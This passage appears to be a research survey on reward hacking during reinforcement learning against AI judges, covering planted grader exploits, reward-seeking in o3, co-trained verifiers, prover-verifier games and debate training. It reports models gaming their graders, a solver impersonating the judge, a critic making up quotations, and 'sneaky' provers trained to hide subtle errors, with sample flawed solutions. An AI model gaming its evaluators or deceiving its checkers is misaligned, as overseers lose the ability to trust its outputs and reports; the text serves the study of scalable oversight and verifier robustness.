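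To test this, the researchers planted the tricks at different rates in a small model's fine-tuning data, then trained the model on a judge's verdicts alone. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 36 main runs, and the trick with the highest exposure came first in all 12. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs, and the trick that the model used most often came first in only two.

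Planting the tricks was necessary because this model, with 1.5 billion parameters, rarely used them by itself: they appeared in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Even if a judge had accepted every one, the tricks would have earned about 0.03 rewards per step. The tricks that spread had first earned at least 234 rewards. Reaching 234 at the natural rate would take more than 8,000 steps, and these runs lasted 300. Much longer training might therefore produce exploits that don't appear in a short trial.

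Blocking a trick may not help for long. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with the winning trick blocked, the model found another one, only 10 steps later than it had found the first in one run and 20 steps later in the other. Exposure doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit. In several runs, a trick that the judge accepted more often eventually replaced the original winner. In the exponential formula, likewise, an output's reward matters more relative to its original share as β grows.

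All of the exploitation happened on hard problems. The vulnerable judges accepted only about a fifth of answers to these, so an accepted trick was usually one of the few successes in its group, and training reinforced it about 2.6 times as strongly as on easy problems, where most answers passed. For a persuader, the equivalent of a hard problem is a claim with little honest support. The prosecutor that had to convince a stubborn juror similarly relied more on fabrication.

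One judge, xVerify, resisted all 14 tricks. It has only half a billion parameters and was built specifically to check answers. It accepted each trick on at most 0.4% of problems, and no model learned to exploit it. But these were known tricks on problems with integer answers, and a larger model might invent others.

### Models that aim at the grader

A model that can work out what its grader rewards can find an exploit without stumbling on it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This could make exposure much harder to measure in advance, because a model might hardly ever use a trick until it concludes that a particular grader would accept it.

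Reward-seeking is difficult to detect when the grader rewards what the developers want, since an honest model would behave the same way. Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tuned two copies of a model on separate sets of invented documents in which the grader's rewards conflicted with the developers' wishes. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

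They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The model's beliefs about the grader affected its behavior much more late in the run than early on. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

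Later versions also sided with the grader more often on trivial matters of coding style. Their choices changed comparatively little when two authorities other than the grader conflicted, so they weren't simply becoming more responsive to the documents. The trend toward the grader was stronger on some tasks than on others.

Learning to exploit one grader may make a model more attentive to graders in general. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behavior by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

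The effect may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) did not find it when trying the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This may be because o3 had far more reinforcement learning, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

In theory, the result should depend on the training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, uses a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model.

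Suppose a training run contains 10,000 tasks. If they all come from one environment, a trick that works only there could earn a reward on all 10,000. If they come equally from 100 environments, the trick could earn a reward on only 100. A habit of working out what the grader scores highly could earn a reward on all 10,000 tasks in either case.

But doing what the user wants also works across environments, so varied environments alone wouldn't necessarily favor reward-seeking over honesty. Reward-seeking has an advantage where graders make mistakes that a model can anticipate. It could also spread without earning any reward itself. In a simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a trait became more common only because it tended to accompany actions that earned more reward.

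### Updating the verifier as the model learns

If the verifier is frozen during training, the model has time to find the verifier's errors and keep exploiting them. A second model that criticises answers can offer some protection. Developers can also keep training the verifier on the model's latest output.

*RL Tango* (2025) trains one model to write math solutions and another to check each step. The generator gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. It also gets a smaller reward from the verifier, positive for each step the verifier marks correct and negative for each step it marks incorrect. The verifier is rewarded when its overall judgment of the solution matches whether the final answer was correct, and it gets a bonus for proper formatting. The verifier updates once for every three generator updates.

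At first, the verifier learned to call every solution incorrect, which easily earned a high reward while the generator was usually wrong.

The researchers fixed this by giving the rarer kind of solution more weight, in inverse proportion to the square root of how often it occurred. If 90 of 100 solutions were wrong, the wrong ones would count three times as much in total as the correct ones, instead of nine times. With this correction, the generator's average accuracy on five sets of competition problems reached 46.1%, compared with 37.0% for a model trained on final answers alone.

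A smaller experiment shows why both the generator and the verifier need to learn. The task was to join the last letters of several words, and the researchers knew the correct result of every step. When they froze the verifier, its feedback was so poor that the generator ended up less accurate than one trained without any verifier. The verifier soon stopped improving when they froze the generator instead, because it was no longer trained on new kinds of mistakes.

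*RL Tango* also limits how much damage the verifier can do. In the main version, the weight on the verifier's feedback falls from 10% to 0.1%, partly to prevent reward hacking. By the end, nearly all of the generator's reward comes from the known answers, so the method's success doesn't show that the verifier could withstand a generator that depended on its verdicts.

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained one model to write computer programs and to judge them in pairs. As a writer, it earns 1 if its program passes all the tests. As a verifier, it gives each of two programs a score between 0 and 1, and the tests determine whether the right score was 0 or 1. It earns nothing for a score more than 0.2 away from the right one. For a closer score it earns:

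reward = 1 − distance from the right score

The reward for the pair is the average over the two programs. The 0.2 limit was needed because the verifier otherwise learned to give every program a middling score. Under the limit, a score of 0.5 earns nothing, whereas it would otherwise always have earned half the reward without indicating whether the program worked.

Another problem arose when the verifier trained on pairs of programs that were both wrong. The model could start writing empty or obviously broken programs, because recognising them as wrong earned an easy reward. Singh and colleagues prevented this by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program, so a model that wrote only empty programs would earn no reward in either role.

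Judging programs in pairs also made the verdicts more informative. In one example, a verifier that scored programs one at a time gave 12 of 16 programs the maximum score, although only four were correct, and then chose a wrong one. When it compared them in pairs, it chose a correct one.

Joint training also improved the programs the model wrote. Its first attempts were correct 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points more often, depending on the benchmark, than those of a model trained only to write programs. Singh and colleagues also tried training the verifier on programs the original model had written in advance. That verifier did worse on all three benchmarks than one trained on the model's current programs, even though the tests had labelled both sets.

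A co-trained verifier needs new output to check and new ground truth to check it against. If the two sides were rewarded only for agreeing, one could submit empty programs, the other could call them correct, and both would receive full reward. An answer key or a set of tests can label thousands of new attempts with almost no extra work, but a fact-checker has no answer key for new public claims. Altering claims already known to be true, as Aarnes and Setty did, wouldn't provide labels for claims about events that nobody has investigated yet.

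Neither system rewarded the generator much for deceiving the verifier. *RL Tango*'s generator could get a small extra reward for steps that only looked correct, and *V1*'s generator got no reward from the verifier's scores. Prover–verifier games do train a model to deceive, rewarding it in one role for helping the verifier reach the right verdict and in another for fooling it.

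## Prover-verifier games

In a prover–verifier game, a strong model (the prover) writes answers and a weaker one (the verifier) judges them. The prover may be honest or dishonest, and the aim is to train a verifier that can safely use its help either way. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the version that later work builds on. Training rewards the prover when the verifier says "yes", whatever the truth, and rewards the verifier for being right. Their goals therefore align when the correct answer is yes and conflict when it is no.

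In one experiment, each image was a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares containing a single plus sign, and the verifier had to decide whether the plus was blue. The verifier could see only part of the image, so it needed the prover to send it a position to check. The prover learned to send the position of the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise, it sent the position of whatever looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier checked there and answered no.

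High accuracy in training doesn't prove that a verifier is checking the prover's messages, because it might have learned to spot some quirk that gives away the false ones. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it, then optimised the messages directly. The verifier still recognised every blue plus, and false messages fooled it at most about 1% of the time, whereas they always fooled a verifier trained only with a helpful prover.

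### Why the verifier commits first

Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game, which differed in who chose a strategy first and when the players learned the problem. If the prover chooses first, its best strategy is to send messages that contain no information about the answer, because the verifier would use any information against it. If both choose at once, the verifier may ignore the prover, which then has no reason to send anything useful. A verifier that knows the problem before it chooses a strategy can choose "always say yes" if yes is correct, but that strategy doesn't help with any other problem.

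In the version that works, the verifier commits to a rule before it sees the problem, and the prover then responds, as in the leader–follower models of spam filtering. Anil and colleagues proved that the players in this version are in equilibrium exactly when the verifier has a reliable way of checking proofs.

### Completeness and soundness

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted the game to language models that solve grade-school math problems. The verifier judges whether a written solution is correct. The prover has two roles, helpful and sneaky. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong ones that do.

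Let x be a problem, and let h(x) and s(x) be the solutions that the helpful and sneaky provers write for it. Let correct(x, z) be 1 if solution z reaches the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. The verifier gives each solution a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1. Two properties together make the helpful prover checkable:

- **Completeness:** for every x, correct(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every x and every possible prover s, if correct(x, s(x)) = 0, then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

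In other words, the helpful prover always finds a right answer that the verifier accepts, and no prover can get a wrong answer accepted. The verifier minimises its average error over the two provers:

½ · average of loss(v(x, h(x)), correct(x, h(x))) + ½ · average of loss(v(x, s(x)), correct(x, s(x)))

The loss is zero only when the score equals the truth. The provers maximise:

½ · average of r(v(x, h(x)), correct(x, h(x))) + ½ · average of r(v(x, s(x)), 1 − correct(x, s(x)))

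The reward r must always be higher for a solution that fits the prover's role than for one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, it must increase with the verifier's score. For example, r can equal the verifier's score for a solution that fits and −1 for any other. A sneaky prover would then get 0.7 for a wrong solution that the verifier scored at 0.7, and −1 for a correct one.

The theorem is that a verifier and its two provers are in a verifier-leading equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness both hold. Equilibrium requires soundness because, if the verifier gave any wrong solution a score above zero, the sneaky prover could get a higher reward by switching to that solution, and the verifier would then have made an error that a better rule could have avoided.

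That argument assumes that the provers can be any function from problems to solutions, so that a prover exists to exploit every flaw in the verifier. A real language model can implement only some of these functions, and training finds only some of those. A flaw that no prover finds does not increase the verifier's loss, so training does not push the verifier to correct it. The proof also assumes that some available verifier makes no errors. A small model may be unable to judge hard problems without error, and its best rule could still be unsound.

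In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) found a similar weakness in the 2021 theorem. They constructed a problem in which equilibrium no longer guarantees reliable proofs once the original restrictions on the players' strategies are relaxed. Their own version allows some errors. For example, a verifier might have to accept valid proofs at least 95% of the time and reject invalid ones at least 90% of the time, regardless of the prover. The verifier also minimises its worst-case error rather than its average error. This restores the guarantee, but worst-case error is much harder to train against, and their experiments with language models didn't attempt to minimise it directly.

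Those experiments let the verifier ask follow-up questions. GPT-4o played the prover, and the smaller GPT-4o mini had to decide whether programs contained bugs, which typically changed only seven characters. Several rounds of questions raised accuracy by around 11% over that of a verifier trained alone.

Giving frozen models the same two roles provides no formal guarantee. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes such a system and acknowledges that the prover may persuasively defend wrong answers. The system hides the verifier's reasoning from the prover, which should make the verifier harder to game, though the prover can try again if it fails.

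### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used models from the GPT-4 family. They took a standard set of grade-school problems, added 100,000 synthetic ones, and trained the verifier on one half of the collection and the provers on the other.

Each round starts with the verifier. It trains on solutions from the original model and from the provers of every earlier round, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each. The training compares pairs of solutions to the same problem. If the correct one scores 2 and the wrong one 0, the verifier is in effect 88% sure which is which:

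1 ÷ (1 + e^−(2 − 0)) ≈ 0.88

Training pushes that figure up. (In practice the scores can be any number, not just those between 0 and 1.)

The researchers then freeze the verifier and train the provers against it with reinforcement learning. Both provers are the same model with different prompts. In the sneaky prompt, the researchers ask for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid, and warn of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious. In the main experiment, a round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones.

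At the start of each new round, the verifier and the provers return to their original weights. Only the verifier's training data changes, because the latest provers' solutions are added to it. The verifier therefore benefits from every past attack, while the sneaky prover has to rediscover its tricks each round. This matters for whether fact-checkers can keep pace with persuaders, because a real persuader would remember its tricks.

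### Later rounds and verifiers of different sizes

The sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to find an exploit as the rounds went on. Sharing weights with the helpful prover might have held it back, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers that were only ever sneaky, using three different rewards. When the verifier had been pretrained with a thousandth of the compute used for the prover, two of the three attacks kept finding exploits until round 4. When it had been pretrained with a hundredth, none of them succeeded after round 0 within 8,000 steps.

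The verifier could not have passed this test just by becoming harsher towards every solution, because two of the attacks counted as successful when wrong solutions scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones, and the third when the attacker's accuracy fell below 20%. The verifier also got better at choosing the best of many solutions, half of them correct, so it learned more than how to resist attackers. But an attack that fails in 8,000 steps might succeed in 80,000, and the researchers say their set of attacks is far from complete.

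The exploits also changed. In one wrong solution from round 0, the sneaky prover writes that 45 + 90 = 110, that three hours is 150 minutes, and that 150 − 110 = 33. In a round 3 solution, it calculates the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. Its only error is to calculate that this takes 3.25 gallons, which it rounds up to 4. The correct figure is 2.875, which rounds up to 3. When GPT-4 rated small portions of such solutions, the average rating was higher in later rounds, but at least one portion still received a very low score. The stronger model apparently detected the flaws that the small verifier missed.

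Verifiers with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable and led to weak provers that wrote gibberish. Verifiers as large as the prover didn't become more robust, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't check solutions at all. They also suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

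They also say that poor tuning might explain both failures. They tuned the mixture of old and new solutions only for the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power, then reused it for the other sizes. They chose that mixture partly because it made robustness rise from round to round, so the rise at that size is less surprising. The success with a hundredth of the prover's computing power is better evidence, because they did not tune the mixture for that size.

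A later game suggests that training can work even when both players are the same size. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model (the sneaky model) to insert errors into single steps of mathematics solutions and another copy (the critic) to spot them. The critic's accuracy on one benchmark rose from 70.8% to 77.7% in two rounds. How closely the players' current skills matched seemed to matter more than their sizes. When the second round used a sneaky model that beat the current critic only 13.2% of the time, the critic's accuracy fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. The same sneaky model beat the previous critic 32.5% of the time, and training on that contest produced the 77.7%.

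However, the critic became worse at catching errors on a benchmark of longer solutions. The share of wrong steps it caught fell from 64% to 53%, while the share of correct steps it accepted rose from 46% to 68%. Its overall accuracy rose because it raised fewer false alarms.

### Three ways to reward a prover

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards, which treat convincing and correct solutions differently. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions to one problem, and the verifier scores them 3, 1, 4 and 0, an average of 2. The rewards would be:

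| Solution | Verifier's score | Score only | Correctness first | Convincingness first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, convincing | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Correct, unconvincing | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong, convincing | 4 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |

The "convincingness first" reward compares each solution's score with the average. A solution that scores at or below average gets −1, whether or not it is correct. When a solution scores above average, the helpful prover gains the difference if the solution is correct and loses it if the solution is wrong. For the sneaky prover, these two outcomes are reversed. This design gave the best results, and the findings on verifier size come from it.

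The "correctness first" reward is closer to the theory but worked less well. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed fell between rounds 1 and 3 and began to rise only in round 5. The researchers think the two provers drifted into different styles. If the sneaky prover numbered its steps and the helpful prover didn't, a verifier could score perfectly in training by looking for numbered steps, without checking any arithmetic. A persuader that stopped numbering its steps would then fool it.

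To test for this, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small classifier to predict which prover had written a solution. With the correctness-first reward, it distinguished the two easily throughout training. With the convincingness-first reward, it was nearly perfect by the end of the first round but little better than chance throughout the last. The second reward presumably gave the sneaky prover more incentive to imitate the helpful one, because a wrong solution earned nothing extra unless the verifier scored it as unusually convincing. Anyone training a verifier this way could run the same check with little compute.

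The score-only reward uses a single prover with no assigned role. The prover maximises the verifier's score until fewer than 20% of its answers are correct, a form of over-optimisation common when training against an imperfect verifier. Its solutions are then added to the next verifier's training data. In later rounds, the prover generally took longer to reach that point. But the verifiers only sometimes became more resistant to the other two attacks, so the defence was partly specific to the attack they had seen.

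### Forty-five seconds per solution

A small verifier is useful partly as a stand-in for a person who can't solve the problem or doesn't have time to check a solution properly. To test whether solutions that the verifier could check were also easier for people to check, Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 contractors to judge solutions in 45 seconds each, without calculators or scratch paper. They collected 15,983 judgments, after dropping four contractors who did no better than chance.

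When the researchers trained a prover for correctness alone, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. It solved each problem in several ways within the same answer, and contractors became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. But they judged the solutions of the game's helpful prover faster and more accurately in later rounds, and by the end found them as easy to judge as the original model's, although the prover had become much better at mathematics. The test included the helpful prover's wrong solutions as well as its correct ones, so the contractors weren't just learning to trust it.

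Kirchner and colleagues also report that people found the sneaky prover's solutions harder to judge as training went on. The evidence for this is much weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten contractors had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. They acknowledge that practice or fatigue could have affected the results. Tired contractors would do worse on later rounds even if the solutions were no more deceptive. The main test, which randomised the order, included no sneaky solutions, so it doesn't show how well people resist a prover trained to deceive.

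Prover-verifier training does, however, produce a model that can mislead verifiers. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using its subtle errors to train critics. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that models trained to mislead verifiers could also manipulate people.

### Separating the answer from the proof

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover wrote readable solutions but solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the prover trained only to be correct. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

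Models trained only for accuracy don't reliably produce reasoning that weaker models can use. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models partial reasoning from 12 stronger ones and measured how often the small models could reach the right answer. Reasoning from the more accurate models tended to be slightly less useful (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for usefulness. But Kimi K2 Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first, so a model can be both accurate and useful to weaker ones.

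One likely cause of the tax is that the prover's working must also serve as its proof. Kim and Lee separate the two. A solver trains only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check, and is rewarded for keeping the solver's answer. A sneaky translator, which knows the correct answer, writes convincing proofs of wrong ones. Completeness now requires only that the verifier accept the translation when the solver was right. Soundness still requires the verifier to reject wrong answers, including those the translator copied faithfully from the solver.

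Kim and Lee prove a matching theorem that equilibrium also requires the translator to be faithful. In their experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model solved 9.6% of test problems before training and 57.0% after. With the translator, it scored 56.9%. Their reproduction of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%.

The accuracy figures are weaker evidence of a complete fix than they seem. The translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so it is unsurprising that the translator did so 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee also note that the prover in their ordinary game had no room to reason before writing its proof, which could explain much of its poor score.

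There is little evidence that the translations are easier to check, which is what matters. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, but there were no tests on people. An example in the paper, which may not be typical, shows that shorter translations aren't always clearer. The task is to find how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 one day and three times as many the next. By round 8, the faithful translator writes that 3 × 42 = 126 and then gives the answer as 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator also writes that 3 × 42 = 126, but gives 126 as the answer. A reader has to add 42 and 126 to know which is right.

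### From mathematics to factual claims

The game relies on an answer key, which new public claims don't have. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less useful where correct answers are hard to obtain, and hope that models that learn to write checkable answers in some subjects will also do so in others. They couldn't test this transfer because they trained on only one dataset.

*SPC* stretched a small supply of labels by testing the consequences of its sneaky steps. A model tried to finish the problem several times from the original step and from the altered one, and the program treated the altered step as wrong only if the success rate fell from at least 75% to zero. A program could not test the consequences of a false unemployment figure so quickly.

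Extra checking can also produce labels. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to find flaws in mathematical proofs without a reference solution. The verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right low score while inventing the flaws, so they trained a second checker to confirm that the flaws were real. To label new proofs, the verifier examined each one many times. A proof got the lowest score that the second checker repeatedly confirmed, or full marks if the checks found no real flaw. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human labels entirely and agreed well with experts' judgments.

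That system had no sneaky prover, so it may be easier to fool than those results suggest. It also depends on proofs containing everything needed to check them, which makes a long search that finds no flaw good evidence that there isn't one. Factual claims lack this feature, so a long search that finds nothing against a news story may only mean that no reliable outlet has covered it.

*SEVA* (2026) comes closer to fact-checking. Its verifier judges whether a document supports a claim, and trains in rounds on adversarial examples of six types of error. The program generates more examples of the types the verifier gets wrong more often. If accuracy were 95% on five types and 75% on the sixth, half of the new examples would be of the sixth type. A second model cross-checks the examples and discards about 15%. This method targets the verifier's weaknesses without waiting for fresh news to label.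 However, the verifier is given the document and doesn't have to find it, and *SEVA* doesn't use reinforcement learning to train a persuader to find errors outside the six types.

New examples matter because a verifier's verdicts affect which steps it has to judge next. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) prove that a verifier trained only on recorded exchanges with an expert can accept many more wrong steps than one trained on exchanges shaped by its own verdicts. If the verifier trained on recordings mistakenly rejects a good step, the generator tries something else, which may contain an error that never appeared in the recordings. Li and colleagues saw a related effect in mathematics, where a frozen verifier made more errors as the generator improved and an updated one made fewer.

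Balcan and colleagues also treat false alarms as often less harmful than misses, because a system can ask its generator to try again. That makes sense for mathematics, but a fact-checker that wrongly labels a true report as false can't fix the mistake by asking for a different report.

Incomplete evidence is a deeper problem than scarce labels, because no amount of training can make a verifier both sound and complete if it reads only the article. A persuader could write the same article, including an invented government table, whether unemployment was 3.5% or 6%. The verifier must then give the same verdict in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

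Roytburg and colleagues found that, in mathematics and logic, reasoning that helped small models finish a problem also tended to help weak monitors check it. The link was weaker when the reasoning relied on facts. A reader can follow each step of a clearly written explanation but can't tell from it whether a quoted figure is real.

A better design for factual claims could follow the game with the plus sign, where the verifier used the prover's message only to decide where to look and then examined the image itself, so it didn't have to believe the message. A persuader could similarly have to name the publication, page and figure that support its claim, and the fact-checker would get the document from the publisher and read it. A false citation would then be as easy to reject as the wrong patch of the image. True claims without an accessible source would go unconfirmed, which would reduce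 completeness, and the fact-checker would need to be able to answer "not enough information".

A persuader could still point only to genuine evidence that favors its side. The verifier would therefore also have to look for evidence the persuader left out, either by searching on its own or with help from a critic rewarded for finding it.

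## Debate: a trained critic beside a weaker judge

In training by debate, a second model acts as a critic and earns reward for exposing flaws in the first model's answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way for people to train models more capable than themselves. In their version, which is a zero-sum game, two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a judge picks the winner.

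Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below a billion. The judge can't count them but can check whether a single number is prime. If the first model gives a wrong total, its count must be wrong for at least one half of the range. The critic says which half, and the first model has to give counts for the two parts of that half. After about 30 splits, they disagree about a single number. To settle the question, the judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up to the count it was split from, and whether that last number is prime.

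Irving and colleagues tried a simple version of debate with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Then an honest player and a liar each claimed a digit and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them. The judge sided with the honest player on 88.9% of images, or 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to one wrong digit in advance.

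### Harder to lie than to refute a lie

Debate depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as a claim to test in each setting, and they give several reasons it might fail. A judge who already believes a false statement may reject a sound refutation. Some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence, while a debate follows one line of argument. The two models also have to be about equally skilled, or the stronger one could tell lies that the weaker one can't refute.

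Training could also fail if both models become honest, lose the ability to catch lies because training no longer includes any, and are then beaten by a model that starts lying again. Spam filters went through a similar cycle in Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues asked whether the assumption holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check. The early experiments with language models didn't settle this. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about long texts that the judge couldn't read. Debate helped weaker judges find the right answer, and more persuasive debaters helped them more. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found smaller and more mixed gains on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see the whole problem. Some of the benefit in Khan's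 experiment may therefore have come from the debaters telling the judge what was in the text.

Neither of those experiments trained the debaters with reinforcement learning. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did train a model to debate copies of itself, and the judge became more accurate. But the model had to argue for an assigned answer to a multiple-choice question, so the training couldn't show whether debate leads a model to give better answers of its own.

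### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model's verdict supplies the reward). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge, a smaller frozen model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

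The same model played two roles. As the solver it wrote a solution, and as the critic it read the solution and wrote a short critique. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. Apart from penalties for length and formatting, the rewards were:

solver's reward = share of the votes for the solver

critic's reward = 1 − solver's reward

If the solver won six of the eight votes, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

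The solver trained without a critic soon learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It started adding comments that imitated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

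With a critic, the solver didn't pick up the habit of impersonation, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

### Measuring how well the judge is doing

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), and they define reward hacking as a fall in it. Ordinary accuracy can hide such a fall when most solutions are correct. Suppose a judge assesses 100 solutions as follows:

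| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 70 (a) | 5 (b, false alarms) |
| Wrong solution | 10 (c, misses) | 15 (d) |

The coefficient is:

MCC = (a × d − b × c) ÷ √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

The judge's score here is (70 × 15 − 5 × 10) ÷ √(75 × 25 × 80 × 20), or about 0.58. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

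Now suppose the solver learns to make its wrong solutions more convincing, and the judge accepts 74 of the correct solutions and 20 of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy falls only from 85% to 79%, but its MCC falls from 0.58 to 0.34.

In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily when the solver trained alone. With a critic it stayed stable for much longer.

### Why the plateau matters more than the peak

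These were the highest accuracies the solver reached on problems outside its training set:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers:

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 0.45

That percentage is less certain than it looks, because it is a ratio of two small differences and the 77.3% comes from a single run. The critic would have recovered 37% of the gap if that run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower.

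The difference after the peak is more important. A developer with no answer key would see the judge's reward rising and couldn't tell that accuracy had begun to fall, so they would get the 72.6% only if they happened to stop at the right moment. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for the rest of training, so the timing mattered much less. But training took longer, partly because only half of each batch trained the solver.

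Kenton and colleagues also checked whether solvers and critics kept improving against each other while the results stayed stable. They matched solvers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. Later solvers did better against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against the same solver until about 25%. They found no clear signs of cycling. But if both sides had mostly stopped improving by 40%, the judge's later stability is only weak evidence that it would withstand opponents that kept improving.

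### The critic learned to exploit the judge too

Adding a critic means that a second model is trying to persuade the judge. In early experiments with no length limit, the critic's responses grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to this by default.

Penalising critiques over a word limit restored the balance. The limit was 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs, and the results were similar at all three, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and sometimes dominated. A short limit leaves the critic less room to explain a subtle error, so it may take away some of the help the judge most needs.

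Asking the critic to be honest made little difference. The standard prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and to raise only errors that changed the answer. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because its reward depended only on votes against the solver. Some of its late objections were fair, such as those pointing out steps the solver had skipped. Others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, and these rarely won a majority of the judge's votes.

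The researchers then weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The solver hacked this judge faster. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With that reply, the solver was almost as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and a critic. The extra turn had not helped with the stronger judge.

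In the debates, the critic often made up quotations or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the solver replied in capital letters with accusations of its own. The judge still did better with the solver's reply than without it, and seemed to focus more on the mathematics. The reply may have helped because the solver could use it to expose made-up quotations, but Kenton and colleagues don't know exactly why debate worked.

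### When the judge got worse and the answers got better

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, ran a similar experiment with less reassuring results. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct as both solver and critic on a standard set of competition problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The solver became more accurate than one trained without a critic, but less accurate than one trained on the correct answers. In the four-turn version, the judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it increasingly rejected correct solutions.

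The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. It also learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then denounce it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The critic persuaded a stronger judge, the same Qwen model, more slowly.

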